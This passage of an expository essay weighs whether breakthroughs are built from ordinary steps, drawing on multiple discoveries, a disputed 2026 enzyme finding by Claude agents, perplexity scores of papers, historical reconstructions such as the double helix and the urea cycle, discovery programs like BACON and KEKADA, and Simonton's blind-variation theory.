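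Only a few per cent of projects in the database lost a race of this kind, but this is weak evidence against Merton because the window for a duplicate is short. Suppose a second team is certain to finish eventually and needs five more years on average, with the same chance of finishing in any month. If the first team's paper comes out six months after its deposit, the second team has only about a 10% chance of finishing in those six months. The other 90% of these discoveries will appear to have a single discoverer, although each would have happened anyway. Protein structures are also unusual in that teams know what they are looking for before they start, so the rate may be quite different for discoveries that nobody was looking for.

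### A disputed discovery by Claude agents

A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to establish independence. On September 23, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI agents had found a new system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA. The new system also has a long array of repeats, next to a partner gene and the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

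*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents had a single brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. They worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came outside the main line of search, when one agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Each of these steps would be ordinary for a biologist looking at the same stretch of DNA, but few biologists would ever have reached that stretch in so large a database.

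Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, relays his account that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not yet published. The team had also regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

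Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre later told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's description implied.

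The agents' logs help with some of this. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use the logs to show that Claude recognised the repeats while examining the DNA directly, and they connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent could have noticed the pattern without a hint, but weaker evidence about why it looked where it did, since a model can draw on its training without mentioning it. Bot Mutiny adds that people directed the analysis in the second phase of the project, after the agents had filed their reports. Outsiders also can't compare the two findings until Mestre's team publishes.

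If the discoveries were independent, they form a multiple, which suggests anyone examining these enzymes closely could have found the pattern fairly easily. Some of Anthropic's critics made much the same point. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said, "Many of us know about these systems." *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what this system does, so it is too early to call it a breakthrough.

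### How unexpected celebrated papers are

Language models can also be used to estimate how probable a discovery was. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with five openly available models: GPT-2, two versions of OLMo, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. They gave each model only papers that appeared after its training data ended, so that the papers would not be in that data. Some may have circulated earlier as preprints, in which case their perplexity scores would be too low.

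The score is *perplexity*, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each token of the abstract after reading the tokens before it. For an abstract of t tokens,

perplexity = 2^(total surprisal in bits / t).

A perplexity of 9 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The models' rankings of the papers by surprise were largely the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.93.

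To check the score, Zhang and Evans collected 33 papers from three lists of notable science in 2024. They also asked 11 scientists to name papers they considered surprising or unsurprising. Llama-3-8B gave these groups the following average scores.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| Named as unsurprising by the 11 scientists | 9.63 |
| *Physics World*'s breakthroughs | 11.02 |
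| Retracted papers | 11.99 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings | 12.19 |
| Papers connected with *Nature*'s ten people of the year | 12.25 |
| Named as surprising by the 11 scientists | 13.20 |

Across four of the models, the averages for the listed breakthroughs fell between the top 15% and the top 27% of all papers, so they were more unexpected than usual but far from extreme. Retracted papers scored about as high, so the score can't be used to separate good surprises from bad ones. It would also be a poor way to find breakthroughs, because more than 350,000 papers are in the top fifth of those that Llama-3-8B scored.

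In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more likely than others to appear both in the 5% of journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited, and in the bottom 5%. They drew on and influenced a wider range of disciplines. Short-term citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. Within the top journals, the more surprising papers received fewer early citations.

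Among 8,005 conference papers, peer reviewers reported less confidence in their judgements of high-perplexity papers and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. For two of the four models, reviewers also disagreed significantly more about the ratings of these papers. The average rating rose with perplexity, but the correlation was only about 0.03, so perplexity accounted for roughly a thousandth of the variation. With samples this large, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant.

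The humanities showed the opposite pattern. Across about 75,000 papers, those with higher perplexity tended to appear in less prestigious journals and receive fewer citations. Zhang and Evans conclude that science rewards surprise but humanistic scholarship doesn't. Perplexity may instead measure something different in the humanities. An abstract about an obscure poet may contain many unusual names and words without presenting an unusual idea, and it may interest fewer readers.

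The same doubt applies to some extent in science. Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words per abstract with synonyms and found that the scores changed by less than half a standard deviation. This shows that small changes of wording matter little, but the swaps left the topic, terminology and style of the field unchanged. One of their examples, a paper on how liquids turn into glass, proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about 2 in a million, a surprisal of 19 bits. The words just before it were "As the solution, the", which many different words could follow. A specialist who had spent months on the flaws of existing analyses might have found the idea behind the word quite natural.

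The scores also differ by too much to be measures of an idea's probability. The papers that the scientists named as surprising averaged about half a bit more per token than ordinary research articles. Over a 250-token abstract, that adds up to about 130 bits, which would make a surprising abstract around 10^40 times less probable than an ordinary one. Surprising ideas can't plausibly be that much rarer, so most of the extra surprisal must come from details of the text that follow from the topic or from the idea itself. Zhang and Evans note that the method may also miss papers that are important for a new technique or dataset, because their abstracts can read like any others.

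### Unusual combinations

Another group of studies avoids the problem of wording by looking at what papers combine. Brian Uzzi and colleagues, in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often it would be if the citations were shuffled at random. Papers that relied mainly on very conventional pairs and added a few highly unusual ones were the most successful, and were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5%.

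That result fits the idea of decomposition fairly well. If a paper consists mostly of familiar material with one or two unusual connections, most of its steps were probably ordinary, with its surprisal concentrated in a few. But the reference list is only a rough guide to those steps, because authors write it at the end and may include work they found after having the idea.

Feng Shi and James Evans, in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), used past papers and patents to predict which topics and which sources would appear together next. Papers with combinations their model rated improbable were more likely to become highly cited. The most surprising ones tended to come from researchers who solved a problem from a distant discipline and published the solution for readers there. When a physicist applies a standard method from physics to a problem in biology, the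 step may be routine for her even though almost no biologist would have considered it. The combination then has a much higher surprisal for science as a whole than for her.

### Why both measurements can be right

Perplexity and multiples estimate different probabilities. A perplexity score reflects how probable a finished text is under a model with general knowledge but no information about the project beyond the preceding words of the abstract. Multiples reflect how likely the discovery was for researchers at the frontier, who had the latest results, a well-defined problem and often years of failed attempts behind them.

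Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and a competent specialist who has completed the earlier steps has a 20% chance of completing the next. The probability of guessing the whole chain at the outset is about 1 in 10 million. Once the first nine steps are published, five teams may attempt the tenth, and there is a 26% chance that at least two will succeed. A general language model might still give the final paper a high perplexity, and historians might correctly list the discovery as a multiple, meaning that more than one team made it independently.

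This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that all ten steps were ordinary. A multiple is evidence only about the steps that the discoverers took separately. An earlier step may have been one person's remarkable idea, which everyone else then built on. In 2012, for example, researchers showed that they could program the CRISPR enzyme Cas9 to cut DNA at a chosen place, and in January 2013 several laboratories reported using it in human cells. The near-simultaneous results suggest that the move to human cells was a likely next step by then, but they don't indicate how likely the 2012 result had been.

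High perplexity doesn't show that an idea was improbable, because an ordinary idea in an unfamiliar setting can also produce it. A more direct test would be to give a model everything the discoverer had read and found by a certain date, then count how often it proposed the discoverer's next step. Researchers would need dated notebooks, letters and drafts, because published papers usually leave out the order in which the ideas came.

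## What reconstructions of discoveries show about the steps

Dated records of this kind survive for a few discoveries, and historians and psychologists have used them to follow the discoverers' work month by month and sometimes day by day. Their reconstructions are the strongest evidence for the view that breakthroughs consist of ordinary steps. They usually find borrowed methods, mistakes and corrections where the finished result suggests a leap.

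The psychologist Robert Weisberg argues in *Case Studies of Creativity* (2020) that every creative advance, including those of recognised geniuses, rests on ordinary analytic thinking, particularly analogy. He opposes the idea that exceptional people break with what they know and jump to something new, which he calls the "genius view" in *Rethinking Creativity*.

Weisberg lists the new features of an invention and looks for the source of each. He begins with a shopping cart that the design firm IDEO created in a week, supposedly by encouraging wild ideas. Its removable baskets let a shopper park the frame and fetch things on foot. IDEO's designers had already watched professional shoppers leave their carts in one place and make trips from there, so the idea was a small step from what they had seen. But Weisberg can only suggest how each solution might have arisen, and his method is more convincing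 when the inventors left detailed accounts.

### The double helix

Weisberg's earlier book *Creativity* (2006) opens with two case studies, one of them on how James Watson and Francis Crick discovered DNA's structure at Cambridge in 1953. Both men later described how they did it.

Watson and Crick borrowed their method from the chemist Linus Pauling, who had recently found the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. Bolinska, in *Models of Information in Structural Biology*, explains that Pauling built physical models and used each known fact to eliminate some of the possible shapes. He relied heavily on a result from chemical theory that the bond linking one amino acid to the next is flat and can't twist. Lawrence Bragg, the head of Watson and Crick's laboratory, had tried the same problem with two colleagues. They built their model to match an X-ray photograph that seemed to show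 a unit repeating every 5.1 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), but they let the bond twist. Pauling kept his model even though its repeat of 5.4 ångströms contradicted the photograph. He was right, and the 5.1 ångström repeat turned out to come from pairs of helices coiling around each other.

Tes' *Describing DNA* quotes Watson as writing that he and Crick would "imitate Linus Pauling and beat him at his own game". In late 1951 they built a model with three chains and the phosphate backbones in the middle. According to ShadowBox Training, they chose three because a single chain seemed too simple to carry information and they couldn't see how two would work. Watson had also misremembered how much water DNA contains when recalling Rosalind Franklin's X-ray measurements. Franklin saw at once that the phosphates had to be on the outside, where water could reach them. Bragg told Watson and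 Crick to stop.

In January 1953 Watson and Crick learned that Pauling had proposed his own three-chain structure, also with the backbones in the middle. Scientific American's *The structure of DNA, 61 years later* calls it an embarrassing mistake that violated basic chemistry. Watson and Crick resumed work. A colleague showed Watson one of Franklin's newer photographs without her knowledge, and it clearly indicated a helix. Crick inferred from a report of her measurements that the molecule had two chains running in opposite directions.

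Watson first tried pairing each base, the part of DNA that varies along the chain, with another of the same kind. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told him that the textbooks showed some of the bases' hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. After correcting their positions, Watson found that adenine paired with thymine has almost the same shape as guanine paired with cytosine. The pairs fitted between the chains, and they explained Erwin Chargaff's earlier finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine.

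Crick (1979) wrote that the path to the double helix was "fairly commonplace" and that only the molecule was special. He compared it with his work on collagen, a structural protein, where the data were just as misleading and the false solutions just as numerous. Yet nobody has written a book about the race to find collagen's triple helix. A result's importance can therefore make the route to it seem more extraordinary than it was.

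If the discovery of DNA's structure contained a surprising step, it may have been the decision to work on DNA for so long. Crick thought he and Watson deserved credit mainly for choosing the right problem and sticking to it. Geneticists had known since the 1920s that it was important to find out what genes were made of, but he recalled that practically nobody else was willing to learn all the fields this required. DNA can have a regular structure and still carry information because its different base pairs have such similar shapes. Nobody could know that beforehand, so there was a respectable argument for not studying DNA. Its X-ray pattern showed a very regular structure, and genetic material must be irregular to carry information, so the pattern seemed unlikely to reveal anything interesting.

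### Krebs and the urea cycle

Memoirs are weak evidence about individual steps. In his foreword to Watson's *The Double Helix* (1968), Bragg writes that it is hard to tell one's own idea from one absorbed in conversation. The historian Frederic Holmes had better evidence when he studied the biochemist Hans Krebs, because he could compare Krebs's recollections with his laboratory notebooks.

In 1931, at Freiburg, Krebs set out to learn how the liver turns ammonia into urea. He had worked for Otto Warburg, whose laboratory kept thin slices of tissue alive in solution, and he applied the technique to liver. He and a student, Kurt Henseleit, added one substance after another and measured how much urea the slices produced. Most substances made little difference. In November they tried the amino acid ornithine together with ammonia, and urea production rose sharply.

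Krebs considered whether ornithine was supplying the nitrogen in the urea. But a small amount led to far more urea than its own nitrogen could account for, so it had to be acting as a catalyst. Biochemists already knew that an enzyme in the liver splits the amino acid arginine into ornithine and urea. If the liver could also turn ornithine back into arginine, the reactions would form a loop. Krebs completed the loop with citrulline, another amino acid, and published the cycle in 1932:

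ammonia + carbon dioxide + ornithine → citrulline + water

citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water

arginine + water → ornithine + urea

The ornithine returns at the end, so a little of it can help to produce a lot of urea.

This case shows how feedback can make a lucky-looking step ordinary. Picking ornithine at random from, say, 50 candidates has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, but someone who tests all 50 and measures the urea each time is certain to find it.

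The last steps may look more natural now than they did then. Paigen (1951) describes Trowell's experiments on whole livers, which confirmed that ornithine stimulated urea production but found that citrulline did so only briefly. Trowell concluded that the results didn't support the ornithine cycle and that the mechanism was still unknown. Krebs disputed this, and biochemists now accept the cycle, but at least one specialist had the relevant evidence and still wasn't convinced.

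### Programs that repeat discoveries

Herbert Simon and his colleagues treated discovery as ordinary problem solving, in which a scientist searches a space of possibilities using rules of thumb to choose what to try next. If that is all discovery takes, a computer program with similar rules should be able to repeat famous discoveries.

BACON, which Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and others developed in several versions, looks for laws in tables of numbers. Three of its rules are enough to find Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion:

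- If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

The table below applies these rules to each planet's distance from the sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and its period, P, in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
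| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Across the planets, distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D by D/P to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

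Kepler looked for a relation between the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods from the 1590s and found it only in 1618. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that the designers of BACON, a program that rediscovered this relation, had done the hard part for it. They had given it only distances and periods, so it did not have to work out which quantities to relate. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, and at various times he tried to explain the orbits with nested geometric solids and musical harmonies.

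In a related dispute about programs that draw analogies, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied to Hofstadter's group in *Analogy Just Looks Like High-Level Perception* (1998). They defended dividing a mental process into parts and studying each separately. The same defence works for BACON if the claim is only that finding the law takes three routine calculations once someone has chosen the right two variables. BACON's success doesn't show how likely anyone was to choose those variables.

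KEKADA, by Deepak Kulkarni and Simon, makes more of the decisions itself. They acknowledge in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988) that Holmes's history of Krebs made the work possible. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes the program's 43 rules, which they drew from records of scientists at work. KEKADA proposes experiments and predicts each result before receiving it. If it predicts urea at a rate of 2 to 10 units and the result is 20, it drops its current plan and investigates the surprise. It may try to make the effect larger, test related substances or remove ingredients one at a time.

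In one run, KEKADA started from the fact that ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney. It tried other amino acids, four of which also produced ammonia, and treated the effect as general. It then tested a known type of reaction on alanine, chosen because it is cheap and reactive. Glutamic acid gave less of one product than KEKADA had predicted, so the program focused on this shortfall. It proposed adding arsenite to block a possible side reaction, predicting no change in the ammonia, but the ammonia increased. After it tested related acids without success, its next hypothesis was that the side reaction was using up ammonia. It proposed combining glutamic acid with ammonia, which produced glutamine. Krebs had made the same discovery in 1933.

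KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol and the production of an electric current by a changing magnetic field. Of its 43 rules, 28 apply to any field, 31 were used in more than one task, and none is specific to a single problem. This makes it less likely that each success came from rules written specially for it.

But Kulkarni and Simon chose the problems and supplied much of the chemistry, including the categories that allowed KEKADA to try another amino acid. The user also typed in the result of every experiment. They conceded that KEKADA in that form would not be a good experimental scientist, because real scientists use many more rules and solve many more problems.

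### The Wright brothers

Bradshaw also studied the invention of the airplane, for which other people's failures are unusually well documented. Inventors built and tested at least 100 aircraft designs between 1799 and 1909. Bradshaw and Lienert report in *The Invention of the Airplane* (1991) that only 4 of the 39 craft that the Wright brothers' rivals tested up to 1906 flew further than 300 feet. The Wrights began in 1899 and were flying 24 miles by 1905.

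Most of the Wright brothers' rivals built a complete aircraft, tried to fly it, and then changed it or started again. Octave Chanute's 1896 glider, for example, had six pairs of wings that he could move around. With five pairs in front and one behind, it flew 82 feet. The options that early inventors explored for just nine features, such as the number and shape of the wings, can be combined into 12,960,000 designs.

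Distance flown was also a poor guide. If a glider went 80 feet, its builder couldn't easily tell whether to credit the wings, the tail or an updraught, and builders often followed a moderately successful craft with one that couldn't fly at all.

The Wrights solved the problems separately:

- **Control.** In 1899 they used a five-foot kite to test whether twisting the wings would stop an aircraft from rolling. It did, and they used the method in every craft they built for the next ten years.
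- **Lift.** They flew their first two gliders mostly as unmanned kites and measured the pull with a spring balance. Both produced too little lift, and in 1901 a discouraged Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. They then built instruments to test small wings, including two wind tunnels. With the last of these they measured 50 wing designs in three weeks and found a much more efficient one.
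- **Thrust.** In late 1902 and early 1903 they worked out that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle, and used the wind tunnel to find a good shape for it.

They combined the solutions in the aircraft that flew in 1903.

The benefit is like that of the safe whose dials click. The nine features in the design count have 126 options in total, so a builder who could judge each feature separately would need 126 tests instead of 13 million. The actual saving was smaller because the parts of an aircraft affect one another.

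Bradshaw and Lienert compare the Wrights with their rivals to rule out other explanations. Several rivals also worked in teams, had little money or were skilled at building light structures. The Wrights were unusual in wanting the pilot to control the aircraft actively, but they had largely solved that problem by 1899 and still had to find enough lift and thrust. Missing data don't explain the contrast either. The rivals' trend lines leave out craft that never flew and up to 25 further attempts that were too poorly recorded to include, but few of these would have gone 50 feet, so including them would make the rivals look worse.

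Still, the comparison rests on one successful team, which differed from the others in more than one way. Testing parts separately wasn't entirely new, since Otto Lilienthal had published tables of lift, which the Wrights used and then revised. Culick (2003) considers control about all three axes their greatest technical achievement, though he too attributes their success partly to their way of working.

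George Cayley had separated the problem of lift from that of thrust a century before the Wrights. Anderson, in *The Grand Designers*, describes how Cayley demonstrated the idea with a small glider that used a fixed wing for lift and gravity for propulsion. Many inventors could have used the same idea, but few tested the functions separately, and Bradshaw and Lienert don't know why the Wrights did. Each of the Wrights' experiments was straightforward, but the choice to test the functions separately, which made those experiments possible, may have been quite improbable.

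### Thousands of contributors to one drug

Another kind of reconstruction counts contributors. Williams, Lotia and colleagues (2015), in *From Scientific Discovery to Cures*, traced the research behind ipilimumab, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system, and ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. For each drug, they began with the papers cited in its clinical trials and its application for US approval, then added the papers that those cited.

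| | Ipilimumab | Ivacaftor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the network | 7,067 | 2,857 |
| Institutions and departments they listed | 5,666 | 2,516 |
| Years of research covered | 104 | 59 |
| Scientists ranked as most influential | 15 | 33 |
| Share of the network for which they are hubs | 31% | 49% |

Judging from these numbers, nobody had to get from basic immunology to a cancer drug alone. Much of the work had been published before the final steps began.

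But a paper can be cited without having been necessary, and tracing citations back two rounds will reach thousands of people from almost any starting point. If 50 papers each cite 40 others, and half of those are duplicates, the second round alone adds 1,000 papers, with perhaps 4,000 authors. A drug that failed its trials might have an equally large citation network. Williams and colleagues compared individual scientists with background networks on related topics, but they report no such comparison for the totals.

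The network also can't show how difficult each contribution was. The 15 leading scientists are 0.2% of the total. That share is consistent with a few hard steps among many routine ones, but also with every step being routine and later authors repeatedly citing the best-known laboratories.

### Hindsight and missing failures

Historians choose where a story starts and how finely to divide it. According to *Photography and the Discovery of the Double Helix Structure of DNA*, the attention to Watson and Crick's moment of discovery has obscured the long development of X-ray diffraction photography. Historians who begin in 1951 take the photographs as given and omit the decades of work behind them, which may have included surprising steps. Notebooks leave historians less choice about how to divide the work, because the scientist recorded decisions as they were made, but historians still have to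 choose where to start.

Knowing the answer also changes how the steps look. Anyone who knows the equations of general relativity, for example, can read Einstein's notebooks as heading towards them. *Scientific Discovery: A Philosophical Survey* makes a similar objection to Simon's programs, calling them "postmortem" reconstructions made by someone who already knows the result.

One reply is that good histories include the wrong turns. Watson and Crick's three-chain model was a reasonable attempt at the time, but it failed. Edge's *Watson and Crick Explain How DNA Carries Genetic Information* suggests that the model still helped by giving them something concrete to test. Pauling's failure is more informative, because it shows that the method didn't make the right answer inevitable. He was the best model builder in the world, and he got the structure of DNA wrong using his own method and older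 photographs.

The people who never succeeded are harder to include. Suppose a discovery needs ten decisions, each with three options that a competent researcher would find equally reasonable, and only one option is right. Each correct choice has a surprisal of 1.6 bits. If nothing reveals a mistake until the end, only one researcher in 59,049 will make all ten correctly. A historian who studies that researcher will find ten sensible decisions and no leap of genius. The historian would find the same thing if an experiment had exposed every mistake within a week, even though almost anyone who persisted would then have succeeded.

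A detailed history can therefore show that ordinary moves were sufficient for a discovery, and so refute the claim that it required a kind of thinking that other people lack. Estimating how likely the whole path was requires knowing how many others started from a similar position and where they ended up. Multiple discoveries provide some of that evidence, and Bradshaw and Lienert's survey of failed aircraft provides more. For DNA there were only a few serious competitors, too few to estimate a probability with any confidence.

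## Blind variation and selective retention in creative thought

A history of a successful discovery can easily leave out most of the ideas the discoverer tried and dropped. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell made those dropped ideas central to a theory of creative thought. He argued that people gain new knowledge by producing ideas without knowing which will work, testing them, and keeping the ones that pass. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that this process is fundamental "to all genuine increases in knowledge".

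Campbell's theory, *blind variation and selective retention*, requires a source of varied ideas, a selection process that applies consistent standards, and a way of keeping what passes. Krebs's work on urea fits the theory well, since he tried many substances and built his next experiments on the one that stood out. Selection and retention serve the same purpose here as feedback and retention did in the arithmetic of long chains. Campbell adds that people working beyond what they know can't tell beforehand which ideas are good.

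### What "blind" means

An idea is blind, in Campbell's sense, if the person who produces it doesn't know in advance whether it will work. A blind idea need not be random. For example, a rescue team may search a field square by square, in a strict order that doesn't depend on where the missing person is. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) lists such scans and grid searches, which Campbell had discussed, among the processes that produce blind variations.

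Blind ideas need not be equally likely. A chemist might try the cheapest reagent first 80% of the time. If price is unrelated to whether a reagent works, her choice is still blind.

Campbell never defined "blind" exactly, and he later tried replacing it with "unjustified". Dean Keith Simonton, who fitted the Poisson distribution to multiple discoveries, became the theory's main advocate in the 1980s. He now admits that he added to the confusion by treating "blind" as meaning "random" and calling the theory Darwinian. Campbell's paper didn't cite Darwin, and the philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

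### Simonton's formula

To make the dispute more precise, Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, described each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea. It is 1 for an idea that comes at once, about 0.5 for one that takes an hour or two of intense work, and 0 for one that comes only after the person has put the problem aside for a while.
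- u is the idea's utility, such as the share of requirements that it finally meets. A filament for Edison's lamp had to meet several, including durability.
- v is how much the person knew about that utility beforehand. It is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full expertise.

The idea's creativity, c, is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

The first factor measures originality and the last measures surprise. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) describe this kind of surprise as learning. Someone judges an idea's utility, sees what happens when it is tried, and judges it again. The change in her judgement shows how much she has learned.

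Originality and surprise do not always occur together. If a random number generator prints 5446322662, nobody is surprised, although that sequence had a probability of only one in ten billion. The sequence 9999999999 is equally improbable, but it would make most people suspect a fault.

Suppose a researcher has an unusual idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9), and she had an informed hunch that it would (v = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. If the idea had been more obvious (p = 0.5) and entirely successful (u = 1), with the same hunch, its creativity would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25.

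Simonton also defines an idea's *sightedness*, s, as p × u × v. A fully sighted idea comes to mind immediately because the person already knows it works. The table compares several kinds of idea.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula on a quadratic equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The fairly obvious idea above | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
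| The unusual idea above | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| An accidental discovery that nobody was looking for | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lucky guess scores zero for creativity because it was the first thing the person thought of. Simonton's example is a chemist who tries a common catalyst on a new reaction and finds that it works, without knowing why. Such a result could still be a breakthrough, so the formula doesn't imply that every breakthrough needs a creative idea.

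### How improbable a creative idea has to be

Neither u nor 1 − v can exceed 1, so c can't exceed 1 − p. Rearranging this gives

p ≤ 1 − c.

On Simonton's definition, a highly creative idea can't have been a probable response for the person who had it. An idea with a creativity of 0.9 had an initial probability of at most 10%, or a surprisal of at least 3.3 bits. For a creativity of 0.99, the probability is at most 1% and the surprisal at least 6.6 bits.

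This is only a weak restriction on breakthroughs made of unsurprising steps. If u = 1 and v = 0, an idea with a probability of 10% scores 0.9, and reducing the probability to one in a billion adds only about 0.1, so the formula hardly distinguishes an idea that came to one specialist in ten from one that came to one in a billion. A series of steps with a probability of 10% each is not very hard to complete if a reliable check follows each step.

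The probability p can also apply to the whole idea, before any step has been taken. Suppose a solution needs ten connections, and a specialist makes each one 80% of the time once she has made the ones before it. She will make all ten only 11% of the time. If u = 1 and v = 0.5 for the whole solution and for each connection, the solution has a creativity of 0.45, while each connection scores only 0.10. So an idea can score as fairly creative even though every part of it was the most likely next thought.

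Familiar material can also produce an improbable whole because it can be combined in so many ways. Simonton treats scientific discovery as combination in *Scientific Creativity* (2021). A researcher who knows 1,000 techniques can pair them in 499,500 ways, so a particular pairing may be very unlikely even if she uses both techniques every week.

The formula can't show that creative ideas are blind, because the factor 1 − v makes blindness part of the definition of creativity. Simonton acknowledges that this makes the theory look like a tautology, and that anyone can escape the tautology by rejecting his definition. It is also unclear how to set v for some ideas. Simonton holds that if a rational person had known an idea would work, they would have thought of it first. But a mathematician can miss an idea for years and then see at once that it will work.

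Two of the theory's predictions can be checked against records. Creative people should produce many ideas they don't use, and the order in which they have their ideas should have little to do with how good the ideas are. Sometimes the best idea will be an early one that they set aside and later came back to. Simonton accepts that the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

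### Hits and misses over a career

If people can't tell which of their ideas will succeed, those who try more should have more successes. Bain wrote in 1855 that "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". In 1985 Simonton began to test this with finished works, such as scientific papers and pieces of music, because they are easier to count than thoughts.

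His work led to the *equal-odds rule*, under which people who produce more works have more hits, but the share of their works that are hits doesn't depend on how many they produce. Suppose one scientist writes 100 papers, ten of them important, and another writes 20, two of them important. Both have a hit rate of 10%, as the rule predicts. If only six of the first scientist's papers were important, she would still have more hits than her colleague, but her hit rate would be only 6%.

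Several studies have challenged the claim of a constant hit rate. Simonton writes that he had assumed this claim was equivalent to saying that more attempts bring more hits, and that Boris Forthmann and colleagues proved him wrong in 2021. He still expects more attempts to bring more hits, but he no longer thinks the theory requires a constant rate.

He also gives a more basic reason not to rely on this evidence. Authors have already selected what they publish, and a published paper usually contains many ideas of varying quality. Even a perfectly constant hit rate would show only that scientists can't predict which of their finished papers will impress others. It would be weak evidence of how well they can predict, while still writing, which ideas will work.

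Simonton's own studies of composers suggest that success depends on more than the number of attempts. He examined 911 operas by 59 classical composers, measuring each opera's success partly by how often companies performed and recorded it. A composer's success didn't simply rise with experience, which counts against the idea that expertise steadily improves the odds. But the composer's identity alone accounted for almost half of the variation in success. Fame may explain some of that, since opera houses might revive a minor work because its composer was famous. Apart from that effect, some composers had much better odds than others each time they wrote an opera.

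Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, rejects the use of careers as evidence altogether. In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011), she points out that natural selection explains how organisms become better adapted over time, and asks why a lack of improvement over a person's life should support a theory modelled on it.

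### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

Drafts are better evidence than finished works of the ideas a creator tried and dropped. Picasso numbered and dated 45 sketches for *Guernica*, his 1937 painting about the bombing of a Basque town, and psychologists disagree about what the sketches show. Robert Weisberg, who traces creative work to ordinary thinking and expertise, is among those who see creativity as a systematic search. If so, the sketches should move fairly steadily towards the finished painting, whereas if Picasso was trying out blind variations, they should change without a steady direction.

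Simonton separated the figures in the sketches, which gave him 79 images, and asked five judges to rank them by how far each had progressed towards the final version. One judge favoured the Darwinian theory, two opposed it and two were neutral. Their combined rankings were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.85 out of 1. When Simonton compared the rankings with the dates, he found little tendency for later images to be closer to the painting. One sketch, for example, shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder, an idea Picasso didn't use.

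Weisberg and Richard Hass objected that Picasso might just have been switching between parts of the painting. A sketch of one figure followed by an early attempt at another would look like backtracking, even if both figures were advancing. Simonton's results largely rule this out, because he found the same backtracking within the sketches for each figure.

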